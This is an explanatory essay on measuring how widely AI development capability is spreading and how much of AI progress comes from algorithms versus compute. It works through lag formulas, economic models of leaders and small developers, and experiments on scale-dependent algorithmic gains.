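# Measuring how decentralised and algorithm-driven AI progress is, and which plans would fit

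## What the scenario claims and how each claim could be tested

Developers build a modern AI model by running a learning procedure over very large amounts of text, images and other data. The model's quality depends partly on how much computation they can pay for and partly on how well their methods use it. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make most of the best models, in data centres that cost billions of dollars. People who study AI policy disagree about whether that will last. One question is whether a university group, a start-up or the government of a middling country could build a system close to the best. Another is whether such a system would owe its success to better methods or to more computation.

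Many proposals for managing AI depend on there being only a few developers, with data centres too large to hide. If the answer to the first question is yes, those proposals would be much less effective.

### Basic terms

A model consists of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are adjusted during training. These numbers are called parameters or weights. Computing work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to make a model. Inference compute is the computing power needed to run the finished model.

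Training a large language model costs far more than running it for a day. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 series of case studies for Rethink Priorities, covers GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, and similar models that each took at least 10^23 FLOP to train. It estimates that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $33 million. Running BLOOM, a downloadable model of similar size, cost about $240 a day, and in that time it could produce 150 million English words.

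The frontier means the most capable models at a given date and the developers that make them. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The lag is the time between a leader and a follower reaching the same level of capability. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, while people can use a closed model only through its developer's service. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods and data that lower the compute needed for a given capability.

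Writers use "diffusion" for different things. From here on, it means the spread of the ability to build a competitive model. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) uses it for the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product, which the company estimates from its own telemetry. On that measure, the United Arab Emirates came first, at 70.1%, and the United States, home to most of the frontier companies, came 21st, at 31.3%. The world figure was 17.8%. These figures measure use, and almost nothing can be inferred from them about who could build a competitive model.

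Being able to download and run a model is an intermediate case that is easy to confuse with being able to build one. Rethink Priorities estimated that by late 2022, hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and skill to run a GPT-3-like model on their own set-up. Cottier was also 85% confident that every publicly known such model had been developed by a machine-learning company with more than $10 million in capital, or by a partnership that included one.

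### Where the question came from

In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Bergal (2020) described a class of scenarios in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe version. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The intuition came from machine learning at the time, when large organisations made most of the progress at the frontier but smaller teams were close behind and reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. Bergal thought the scenario more likely if safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI, if software limits progress more than compute does, if the compute available to individuals grows quickly, and if organisations cannot keep software secret for long. Bergal wrote the post as a question to readers and made no forecast.

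Some readers of Bergal's post were not convinced. One argued in the comments that a few people will be able to build AGI before many can, that one of those few probably will, and that events will then move too fast for others to build it too. Another replied that this depends on how often groups that can build AGI go ahead. If each group that could build unsafe AGI had a 1% chance of doing so, about a hundred groups would be able to build it by the time one did.

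In a further reply, a commenter challenged the evidence about small teams. The commenter argued that researchers' time had cost far more than computing on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, so the original teams had little reason to economise on computing and left savings for others to find. The commenter expected this to change once computing became the larger expense, which it had by the time of GPT-3. Rethink Priorities estimated that computing cost about 16 times as much as labour in the average project of that type, with an interval from 3 to 81.

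Cottier's case studies were the first serious attempt to measure how long other developers take to match a leading model. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, seven months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. It took 23 months for outside researchers to be able to download a model as good as GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B. The main obstacle was access to compute, and the next was finding people with the right engineering experience. The sample is nine models from one area of AI, many of the estimates span a factor of ten, and the data stop in 2022, so these figures are not a guide to the present lag.

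*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), a Cambridge dissertation, calls the two worlds "Big Compute" and "Proliferation". Under Big Compute, capable models need large, expensive clusters that a regulator can find. Under Proliferation, this no longer holds because of five developments: small models, hidden models, augmented models (older ones that users improve by prompting or further training), decentralised processes and open-weight models. For instance, US reporting rules at the time started at 10^26 FLOP, so a small model with dangerous abilities would not have had to be reported.

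All five developments would make AI harder to regulate, but they are uneven evidence about who can build it. Whether a model is hidden depends on what its developer reports, and open-weight models may all descend from the work of a few rich developers. Kembery uses "decentralised processes" to mean computation spread over machines in many places, which is different from AI being built by many developers. DeepMind, a large developer, did some of the research on this kind of computation.

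### Who can build, and what drives progress

Bergal's conditions combine two things that can vary independently: what drives AI progress (whether software or compute limits it) and who can take part (whether secrets leak and individuals can afford chips).

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a compact way to keep the drivers apart. They write the performance *p* that a developer gets for an investment of *i* dollars as

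*p = f_a(f_h(i))*

Here *f_h* converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while *f_a* converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. Their example is an ImageNet classifier with 93% accuracy, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Chip performance per dollar doubled roughly every two years, a factor of 4 over the period. Better algorithms halved the compute requirement every nine months, a factor of about 40. Together these give a 160-fold fall in price, close to the actual 200-fold fall, and better algorithms account for most of it.

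Cheaper training alone does not let small developers catch up with large ones. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, where a given level of performance costs less each year, from a performance effect, where a given budget buys more performance each year. Large investors also benefit from the performance effect, so they keep advancing. Smaller developers close the gap only where performance has a ceiling, as with programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and had little room left to improve.

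The two dimensions together give four kinds of world. In the familiar one, progress is concentrated and compute-driven, and a few companies lead because they can afford the largest training runs, as with GPT-3.

Progress could also be algorithm-driven and still concentrated. If one laboratory discovered a much better training method and kept it secret, rivals with just as many chips might still fall behind. Pilz and colleagues expect a milder version of this, since large investors employ many of the best researchers and can keep their discoveries in-house.

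If several rich states had large data centres of their own, AI progress would be decentralised but compute-driven. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have taken early steps in that direction with their state-led models, Falcon and Allam. *Is the cat out of the bag*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the extreme version, in which a few more decades of growth in computing power let almost anyone stumble into AGI with simple code and no new ideas.

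The scenario at issue is the remaining combination, in which progress is decentralised and algorithm-driven. Many groups can find, copy and use better methods, and those methods matter more than the size of the data centre. As a small example, a student can now spend a few dollars to train an image classifier that meets 2017 standards. Both decentralised combinations are high-diffusion worlds, in which many independent groups can develop models near the frontier. A regulator who counts chips would find the states with data centres but miss the groups with clever methods.

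### Five claims and what to measure

The scenario makes five claims, and some could be true while others are false. For example, a method might take an enormous amount of compute to discover but little to copy. Small groups would then be good at copying new methods but would seldom discover them.

1. Researchers can find new methods with little compute. The thing to measure is a method's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match the old method's performance, in a small training run and again in a large one. If the factor is the same in both, a group with a few chips can discover the method and know what it has. If the factor grows with the size of the run (a scale-dependent innovation), the same group sees a trivial gain and drops the idea. GPT-3 is an awkward precedent for this claim. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing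 power for such a model, Rethink Priorities concluded, and lacked only the insight that it would be so useful and that larger models improve so predictably. That is an idea, certainly, but an idea about scale, and what brought it home to them was a finished model that had cost millions to train.

2. Methods spread quickly. They can travel through papers, staff moves, talk or reconstruction from hints, and the general name for this is spillover. The observable is the time between one developer's first use of a method and its first use elsewhere. In the GPT-3 period outsiders could follow this easily, because every developer in the case studies published its model design and training details. Rethink Priorities estimated that, without the papers on GPT-3 and on scaling, another developer would have needed about six months to arrive at either result, with an interval from 1 to 18 months. Cottier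 also gave 70% odds that the leading developers would publish less in future. Secrecy spoils the measurement as well as the spread, since outsiders can only put dates on methods that got out.

3. A developer can train a capable model with modest compute. Here the observable is the smallest amount of training compute with which anyone has reached a fixed benchmark score, tracked year by year. The factor by which it falls annually is the catch-up rate. Costs in dollars are a poor substitute. Kembery cites a projection from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of a given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, which would put a model equal to the best of 2024 in the price range of a family car by 2029. Cheaper chips supply part of any such fall. OPT-175B cost about $1.7 million to train, a seventh of GPT-3's cost, but its chips were up to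 six times as efficient, so better methods may explain very little of the saving. Skill also matters. According to Rethink Priorities, replicating GPT-3 on a total compute budget of about $2 million required staff and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had, whereas with $10 million about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would do. And a fixed score is a stationary target, so the catch-up rate needs the lag beside it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

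4. Enough computing power is available to run the model. The quantity of interest is how much work a group can get from the model in a year on chips that it owns or can rent. For GPT-3-like models this was no great hurdle: Rethink Priorities put the largest viable deployment at $2.6 million of compute, about 20% of the cost of development. Those models answered straight away, however. Newer ones may reason at length before answering or work for hours on a task, and that takes far more inference compute. One of the commenters on Bergal's post sketched why the distribution matters, with one leading system that costs $10 billion to deploy, a hundred slightly weaker ones at $100 million each, and a million weaker still at $10,000 each. Each tier costs the same in total, and the lower tiers together outweigh the leader. As the commenter conceded, the picture changes if running a model is very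 cheap next to developing it, because then the best system exists in many copies and what counts is who controls them.

5. Followers would keep up without the leaders' models. To test this, one would compare the lag of developers who train from scratch on their own data with the lag of developers who distil from a leader's model or start from its open weights. Kembery describes a "slipstream" effect, in which small models improve because large ones do. Microsoft's Phi models, for example, trained partly on textbook-style questions that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had generated, and they matched or beat models with about twice as many parameters. Their low training cost leaves out the cost of GPT-3.5. A follower of this kind can stay close for years and still stall on the day the leaders stop releasing models or shut it out. The comparison is hard to run cleanly. Few developers disclose everything that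 went into their training data, and the web now holds so much machine-written text that a developer may distil from a rival without intending to.

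## What economic models predict about the gap between large and small developers

Two simple mathematical models of the race between large and small developers reach seemingly opposite conclusions, in large part because they measure different things. Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to stay ahead while their older capabilities spread to everyone else. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, expect a developer who never spends more than $1,000 on a training run to end up almost level with the best.

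### Why leaders still arrive first

Pilz and colleagues use three hypothetical developers to show how the access and performance effects of cheaper training interact. One is a company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, one is a smaller company with a moderate budget, and one is an academic or hobbyist with very little money. In their example, a model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level, which no developer can afford to reach at the start.

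Then training becomes more efficient. All three can build better models, but only the big spender, who was closest to the threshold X, crosses it. The smaller company crosses it after a second improvement and the hobbyist after a third, by which time the big spender is well beyond it. The big spender does not need better researchers or secret methods to stay ahead, because each improvement multiplies the three unequal budgets by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

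The adaptation buffer is the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Heim and Pilz call it the "critical period" in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* and expect it to be short. An article in Just Security applied the same reasoning to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for cheap training, arguing that OpenAI or Google would also gain if they used equally efficient methods on their much larger clusters.

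Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone has equal access to better chips and methods, and that developers have only the models they train themselves. They then relax each assumption. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest companies, which widens the gap. Access to methods has also become less equal. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. The gap narrows when a leading developer releases its model's weights or has them stolen, because others then get the capability immediately.

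They also make an exception for specialised models. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth as much as GPT-3. A small laboratory could be the first to develop a dangerous biological tool of that kind, so the claim that leading developers reach new capabilities first applies mainly to general-purpose models.

The argument depends most on equal access, because followers could close the gap if some improvement helped them more than it helped leaders. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that compiles statistics on AI, looks for such an improvement. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Inventing better methods does not obviously favour poorer developers, because testing them takes a lot of compute. Leaders and followers can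 also copy each other. Distillation does favour followers, and the essay guesses, with low confidence, that it shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it.

### How long a follower needs

A little algebra turns this into a lag. Suppose a leader has just trained a model with *C* FLOP, and a follower has 1/*G* as much compute. Each year the compute needed to match that model falls by a factor *r*, the catch-up rate, and the follower's compute grows by a factor *g*. After *t* years the follower has (*C*/*G*) × *g*^*t* and needs *C*/*r*^*t*. It draws level with the leader's old model when these are equal, which happens when (*r* × *g*)^*t* = *G*. Taking logarithms,

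*lag in years = ln G / (ln r + ln g)*

With a tenfold gap in compute, a catch-up rate of 3 and no growth in the follower's compute (*G* = 10, *r* = 3, *g* = 1), the lag is 2.303/1.099 years, or about 25 months. A hundredfold gap doubles the lag to about 50 months, because the lag is proportional to the logarithm of *G*. If the follower's budget is fixed in dollars and chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year, the lag for a tenfold gap falls to about 19 months.

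The answer is much more sensitive to *r*. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a US institute that studies AI risk, gives a high estimate that would cut the 25 months to less than seven.

This lag is the time until the follower reaches the leader's present level. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how long agreements to restrain AI could hold, instead defines the lag as the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. The two definitions give the same number only if both sides' compute grows at the same rate. If the leader's compute quadruples every year and the follower's doesn't grow, the leader in the example was at the follower's present level about 11 months ago, but the follower will need 25 months to reach the leader's present level. A chart of past releases can therefore show a short lag even when the follower needs much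 longer to catch up to where the leader is now.

The formula also uses the same *r* for every developer. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the usual shortcut of multiplying training compute by the gain from better methods to get "effective compute". This assumes that a method helps equally at every scale. If some methods work better in large training runs, the follower gains less than the leader, and the true lag is longer than the formula gives.

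Observed lags suggest that the formula also leaves out something that helps followers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding from May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by four months. If both sides quadruple their compute every year, a follower with a tenth of the compute would be that close only if *r* were 250. Either the compute gap behind those models is far smaller than tenfold, or the followers have help that the formula omits, and distillation is the obvious candidate.

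### How a $1,000 budget could nearly catch up

Gundlach and colleagues measure performance by loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in human text. Lower is better. They start from an empirical scaling law that relates loss to training compute:

*L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7*

No amount of compute removes the 1.7, because human text is partly unpredictable. The remaining, reducible loss falls by about 30% with every tenfold increase in compute. Returns diminish steeply, because the tenth such increase takes vastly more compute than the first and removes far less loss.

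Next, two developers each begin with $1,000, enough for roughly 10^20 FLOP. Both benefit from better chips, by a factor *h* = 1.4 a year, and from better algorithms, by a factor *a* = 2.8, which is a doubling about every eight months. The "meek" developer keeps spending $1,000. The leader also multiplies its spending by *s* = 3.57 a year, a figure the paper gets by dividing the historical fivefold annual growth in training compute by the 1.4 due to chips. Effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year for one and fourteenfold for the other. Writing *A* for 1070, *α* for 0.155 and *C₀* for the initial compute, the gap in loss after *t* years is

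*gap(t) = A × [(a·h)^t × C₀]^(−α) − A × [(a·h·s)^t × C₀]^(−α)*

Both terms shrink towards zero. The leader's shrinks faster, so the gap opens at first. Later the leader has little reducible loss left to remove, while the meek developer is still removing some, and the gap closes. Setting the derivative to zero gives the moment of the widest gap:

*T = ln[ln(a·h·s) / ln(a·h)] / (α × ln s)*

With the stated values, *T* is about 3.3 years. Murray, in *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, an article for MIT Sloan, puts the peak at roughly five years. The curve is fairly flat near the top, so the difference matters little. Putting the paper's values into its equations gives these figures for the $1,000 developer:

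| Years from the start | Leader's budget per training run | Gap in loss | Time since the leader was at the follower's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 1.6 years |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 | 7.2 years |

The last two columns show the follower getting closer to the leader in loss but falling further behind in time. Both results follow from the same equations. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, uses slightly different growth rates and finds that a developer on a fixed budget advances at about 0.55 of the leader's pace, so it falls more than five months further behind every year.

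The two models are compatible. The leader stays ahead, as Pilz and colleagues argue, but its lead in loss eventually shrinks, as Gundlach and colleagues predict.

The timing of the peak depends heavily on the scaling law. With an older law, in which loss falls much more slowly with compute, the paper estimates that the peak comes at about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues date the $1,000 start to 2017, which would mean that the leaders' advantage over a hobbyist peaked around 2020, before ChatGPT existed. That is a strange result if loss is supposed to be a proxy for usefulness.

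### Whether a small gap in loss is a small gap in usefulness

One of the paper's two reasons to take loss seriously is that scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against loss. The gap in scores therefore also widens and then closes. The leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that need several correct answers in a row. However, no model in the paper's data scored above 80%, so its fitted curve never rises above that level, and the predicted success rate on a task needing five correct answers in a row never exceeds a third. The predicted size of the gap on long tasks is therefore not very reliable.

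The other reason is a statistical test. An ideal observer that knows the probability each model gave to every token reads text until it is 95% sure which model predicts better. The number of tokens it needs is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, which gives 13 tokens when the gap is largest and about 80 after 15 years. Gundlach and colleagues take this rise as a sign that the models become hard to tell apart, but 80 tokens is only a few sentences. A human reader would need many more, though a company that runs a model on billions of tokens would still have plenty of chances to notice the difference.

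Fogelson and colleagues largely concede the objection. They show that the gap always closes on a measure with a maximum, such as a percentage score. On a measure without one, given some mild conditions on its growth, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log *C*. That function grows extremely slowly. Increasing compute (*C*) a millionfold, from 10^20 to 10^26 FLOP, raises it from 3.8 to 4.1. Most unbounded measures that matter grow faster.

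One of their examples is the time horizon used by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Suppose a task consists of independent steps and one failure ruins it. A model that fails on 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing 69 of them, and a model that fails on 0.5% has an even chance of finishing 138. A difference of half a percentage point in the failure rate therefore doubles the time horizon. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also models the horizon as a function of effective training compute, so a developer whose compute grows more slowly would fall further and further behind.

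The right measure depends on the job. Fogelson and colleagues compare a software engineer who checks an AI's code every few hours with one who wants to give the AI the longest possible task. The cheap model eventually becomes good enough for the first engineer, while the second keeps gaining from the expensive one.

Some capabilities become dangerous once a model passes a threshold. If helping a novice through a key step in making a weapon requires a certain level of skill, a model with twice that skill may not be much more dangerous. The leader has a temporary monopoly on such a capability, as Pilz and colleagues note, and then it spreads. At the growth rates in *Meek Models*, the $1,000 developer reaches a threshold between years 9 and 10 if the leader crossed it in year 5, but only after year 19 if the leader crossed it in year 10. Society therefore has longer to prepare before the later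 capability spreads.

### Spending on inference, and competition

A leader can also spend more on running its models. Gundlach and colleagues model this with a rule from earlier work, in which performance depends on the product of training compute and inference compute, so halving one and doubling the other leaves performance unchanged. Under this rule, extra inference spending has the same diminishing returns as extra training spending.

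They also model a user with a fixed budget of one cent per million tokens. They conservatively estimate that prices fall fast enough for the user to run a model nine times larger each year. The compute needed to train a model well grows with the square of its size. Including better algorithms, the user therefore gains access to over 200 times more effective compute each year, while the leader's effective compute grows fourteenfold. The user soon reaches the ceiling, which is the best model in existence. This is a reasonable account of cheap access to AI, but we can infer little from it about who can build AI.

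Neither answer covers the case where a leading developer uses its chips to run many more copies of its model. Fogelson and colleagues leave for future work both the economic returns from doing more tasks and the case where one developer's training and inference budgets both grow. Pilz and colleagues do consider the number of copies, and suggest that large developers could use their extra copies for defence even after smaller developers match their models.

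A small lead may be enough where rewards go to whoever is best, as in Pilz and colleagues' examples of trading, law and entertainment. *Meek Models* accepts that a rival with exponentially growing compute might keep pulling away in competitive games, though returns could diminish again as play approaches perfection. Its follow-up says that its framework cannot represent winner-takes-all contests. In chess, a cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, but that does not help it against a stronger engine. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report on whether an early lead in AGI could compound, makes a related distinction between convergence in capability and convergence in economic outcomes.

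Gundlach and colleagues assume that all AI models learn to predict the same body of human text, which may be the most serious limitation of their result. Reinforcement learning, in which an AI model learns by trial and error, and training on machine-made data can teach skills that the text does not contain. The researchers say they are unsure whether their economic model holds for these kinds of training, which have produced much of the recent progress in reasoning.

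### What should be observed if each model is right

If Pilz and colleagues are right, new general-purpose capabilities should keep appearing first at the developers with the largest budgets, while older capabilities get cheaper. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with compute driving progress at the frontier and the largest efficiency gains coming below it. If a small developer repeatedly reached new general capabilities first, without building on a leader's models, that would be evidence against Pilz and colleagues' account.

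The lag formula predicts that developers with a hundredth of the leader's compute will trail by twice as long as those with a tenth, and that the lag will lengthen whenever the leader's compute grows faster than the follower's. If the compute gap widens for years but the lag does not lengthen, *r* is rising or followers are getting help from the leaders.

*Meek Models* predicts that a developer training from scratch on a fixed budget will first fall behind in loss and in scores on fixed tests, and then catch up. On time horizons and other unbounded measures, the follow-up predicts that the gap will persist and usually widen. Gundlach and colleagues had no training-compute figures to check this, so they used price and number of parameters instead. Among models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rapidly approached the best score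 overall. This supports their claim about using AI but not their claim about training it, because a rich developer may have trained the cheap model. When they grouped models by number of parameters, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing, but they call these data inconclusive. For models with seven billion parameters, they estimate that the gap opened in about 2023 and will be widest in about 2027, so a narrowing after 2027 would be the first real evidence for their claim about training.

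## Experiments on whether better algorithms depend on large compute

The lag formula is correct only if a better method saves small and large developers the same proportion of their compute. Researchers can test this by training models of several sizes with both the old method and the new one. How much compute it took to find the method is a separate question. For example, the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came out of experiments on a single machine with eight chips, but its advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run.

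### How a method's gain changes with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), some of whom also wrote *Meek Models*, ran the most direct test in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to trace that gain to particular inventions.

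They write the compute-equivalent gain as a function of scale, *f*(*C*). If the old method reaches a certain loss with *C* FLOP, the new one reaches the same loss with *C*/*f*(*C*).

Their first experiments were ablations, in which researchers replace one component and measure the effect. The group put older components back into a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, one at a time. Moving a normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, to its modern position improved results by a factor of 1.87. The modern way of encoding word order improved them by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the simple non-linear operation inside each layer) by 1.17. Different schedules for the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, made a difference of less than 5%.

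Combining these improvements yields less than the product of their separate gains. That product is 21.7, including the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network, but the group measured a gain of only 7.9 when it compared a complete modern Transformer with a complete LSTM. For four refinements made since the first Transformer, the product is 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33. The group suggests this is probably because components are suited to one another, much as a Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T. A developer who adopts ten published tricks should therefore expect a much smaller gain than the ten papers together claim, especially since papers that introduce a method tend to report larger gains than later papers that test it.

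The next experiments compared LSTMs with Transformers at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, while a Transformer processes all the tokens of a passage at once and learns which of them bear on each other. The group trained both on the same web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each. They then fitted a curve to the best loss that each design reached with a given amount of compute:

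*L(C) = 39.7 × C^(−0.067) + 1.9* for the LSTM

*L(C) = 86.2 × C^(−0.093) + 1.9* for the modern Transformer

The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, because its exponent is larger. Solving both equations for the same loss gives the gain at several levels:

| Loss | LSTM's compute (FLOP) | Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 8.5 × 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 7 |
| 4.9 | 5.5 × 10^16 | 4.8 × 10^15 | 11 |
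| 4.4 | 8.4 × 10^17 | 3.4 × 10^16 | 25 |
| 3.9 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 3.8 × 10^17 | 62 |

(The first row is slightly below the reported 7.9 because the published exponents are rounded.) Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage. When the group put all four older components back into the Transformer at once, the exponent changed only from 0.093 to 0.089. At least in this range, the refinements therefore help small and large runs about equally, while the change of architecture helps large runs more.

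The experiments were run at very small scale, however. The largest Transformer had about 29 million parameters, while OPT-175B, the 2022 model that matched GPT-3, has about six thousand times as many. The LSTM runs stopped at around 10^17 FLOP, so even the last two rows of the table extrapolate the LSTM's curve.

### Extrapolating to the frontier

The other scale-dependent change that Gundlach and colleagues identify corrects how developers divide compute between model size and training data. Under a rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with 100 times more compute would build a model 29 times larger and train it on 3.5 times more data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found, with the Chinchilla model, that the model should be only about 8 times larger and the data about 12 times. The two rules give nearly the same result at 10^20 FLOP, where switching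 saves about 20% of the compute. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching makes compute use 3.7 times more efficient at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the frontier in 2023, and about 18 times more efficient at 10^24. They calculated these gains from Hoffmann's published equations and did not train models to check them.

Extending all the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP gives a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold from everything that seems not to depend on scale, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the paper uses logarithms to calculate each one's share of the total. The two scale-dependent changes together give a factor of 1,309, so their share is ln 1309 / ln 3360, or 88%. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give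 over ten years.

The total is very uncertain. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still agree with the measurements at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. Under a harsher version of the same change, it ranges from 17 to over two million. The scale-dependent changes make up most of the gain in each case. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic because it spans five orders of magnitude, and points out that the pattern of scale-dependence might change with scale. Another weakness is that researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers, but hardly anyone has done the same for large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

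The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows over the range they cover, and Sanderson's group, discussed below, reaches the same view from other papers. However, the experiments are weak evidence for any particular number at the frontier. It is also unclear whether the pattern is a law of nature or a result of what developers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the field may have found methods that suit large runs because it was scaling up. If compute had been limited over the long term, researchers might have found methods that made better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

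### Why the measured rate depends on the baseline

When gains depend on scale, the speed of algorithmic progress depends on the old method used for comparison. Suppose a new design has a tenfold gain over an old one at 10^20 FLOP, and the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A developer switches to the new design in year 0, never improves it, and uses ten times more compute each year.

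| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over the old design | Gain over the new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^20 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 10^21 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 10^22 | 40 | 1 |
| 3 | 10^23 | 80 | 1 |

Efficiency doubles every year when measured against the old design but doesn't improve at all when measured against the new one. The second description is more natural, since nobody invented anything after year 0. Gundlach and colleagues find the same pattern in their own curves, where the efficiency of one sequence of Transformer models grows 63% a year measured against LSTMs but not at all measured against ordinary Transformers.

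A group trying to match today's leaders will use a Transformer, as the leaders did, so the Transformer's huge gain over LSTMs doesn't help it close the gap. It needs improvements on what the leaders used. On the paper's figures, refinements to the Transformer up to 2023 give a gain of between two and three times, and the Chinchilla correction adds almost nothing for a group that trains with 10^20 FLOP. If a follower catches up much faster than that, something other than architecture must explain it.

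Even if algorithmic gains depend on scale, small developers are still predicted to converge eventually with large ones in loss. Fogelson and colleagues say that a method which changes the exponent only rescales one of the growth rates in their equations. They are more worried that leaders will keep their methods secret. That could substantially slow small developers' progress, though they would still converge in the long run as long as some shared progress continued.

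### What small developers still gain

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sort inventions into compute-dependent ones, which give most of their benefit in large runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. They class the Transformer as compute-dependent and estimate from published results that it gave a 20- to 50-fold gain. They class layer normalisation and rotary encoding (the word-order method in Gundlach's ablations) as compute-independent, and estimate a gain of about 1.7-fold for each.

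The group then tested some of the methods on GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Three independent methods together gave a gain of 3.48 in the smaller model. Two dependent methods, which reduce the compute Transformer attention needs on long texts or in large models, made training the smaller model less efficient, with gains below 1 (0.67 and 0.52). Their gains rose to 0.93 and 0.96 in the larger model. Sanderson's group interprets these results as confirming the two classes.

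That reading is generous, because by the paper's own figures neither dependent method beat the baseline at either size. The experiment shows only that their disadvantage shrank in the larger model. The combined gain from the independent methods fell to 1.80 in the larger model, although these methods are supposed to work equally well at any scale. Both models trained for 50,000 steps, well short of convergence, which could have distorted the comparison. The results also seem to contain an error. The larger model with sparse attention, one of the dependent methods, finished with a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542). Under the paper's definition that should mean a gain above 1, but the paper gives 0.96.

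The two studies agree on the Transformer but disagree on mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the model for each token. Gundlach and colleagues did not test it and assume a gain of 2 at every scale. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 7 to 11 and class the design as compute-dependent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two further papers, one with a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other with a gain of 20 at 10^20. The gain grows with compute in both papers, though they differ on its size. If these two papers are right, the large developers' advantage is bigger than the 88% figure implies.

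Some methods help less as scale increases. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) discusses experiments in which a better optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training, loses some or possibly all of its advantage as models grow. Forethought also mentions a paper on filtering out low-quality training text, which helps when compute is scarce and hurts when it is plentiful. Small developers can benefit from such methods even if large ones don't.

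Small developers may have gained most from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on combinations of them. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain, measured by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. These gains overlap, since changing both at once gave a 1.57-fold gain per year, or about 15-fold over the six years, while the product of the separate gains is 44-fold.

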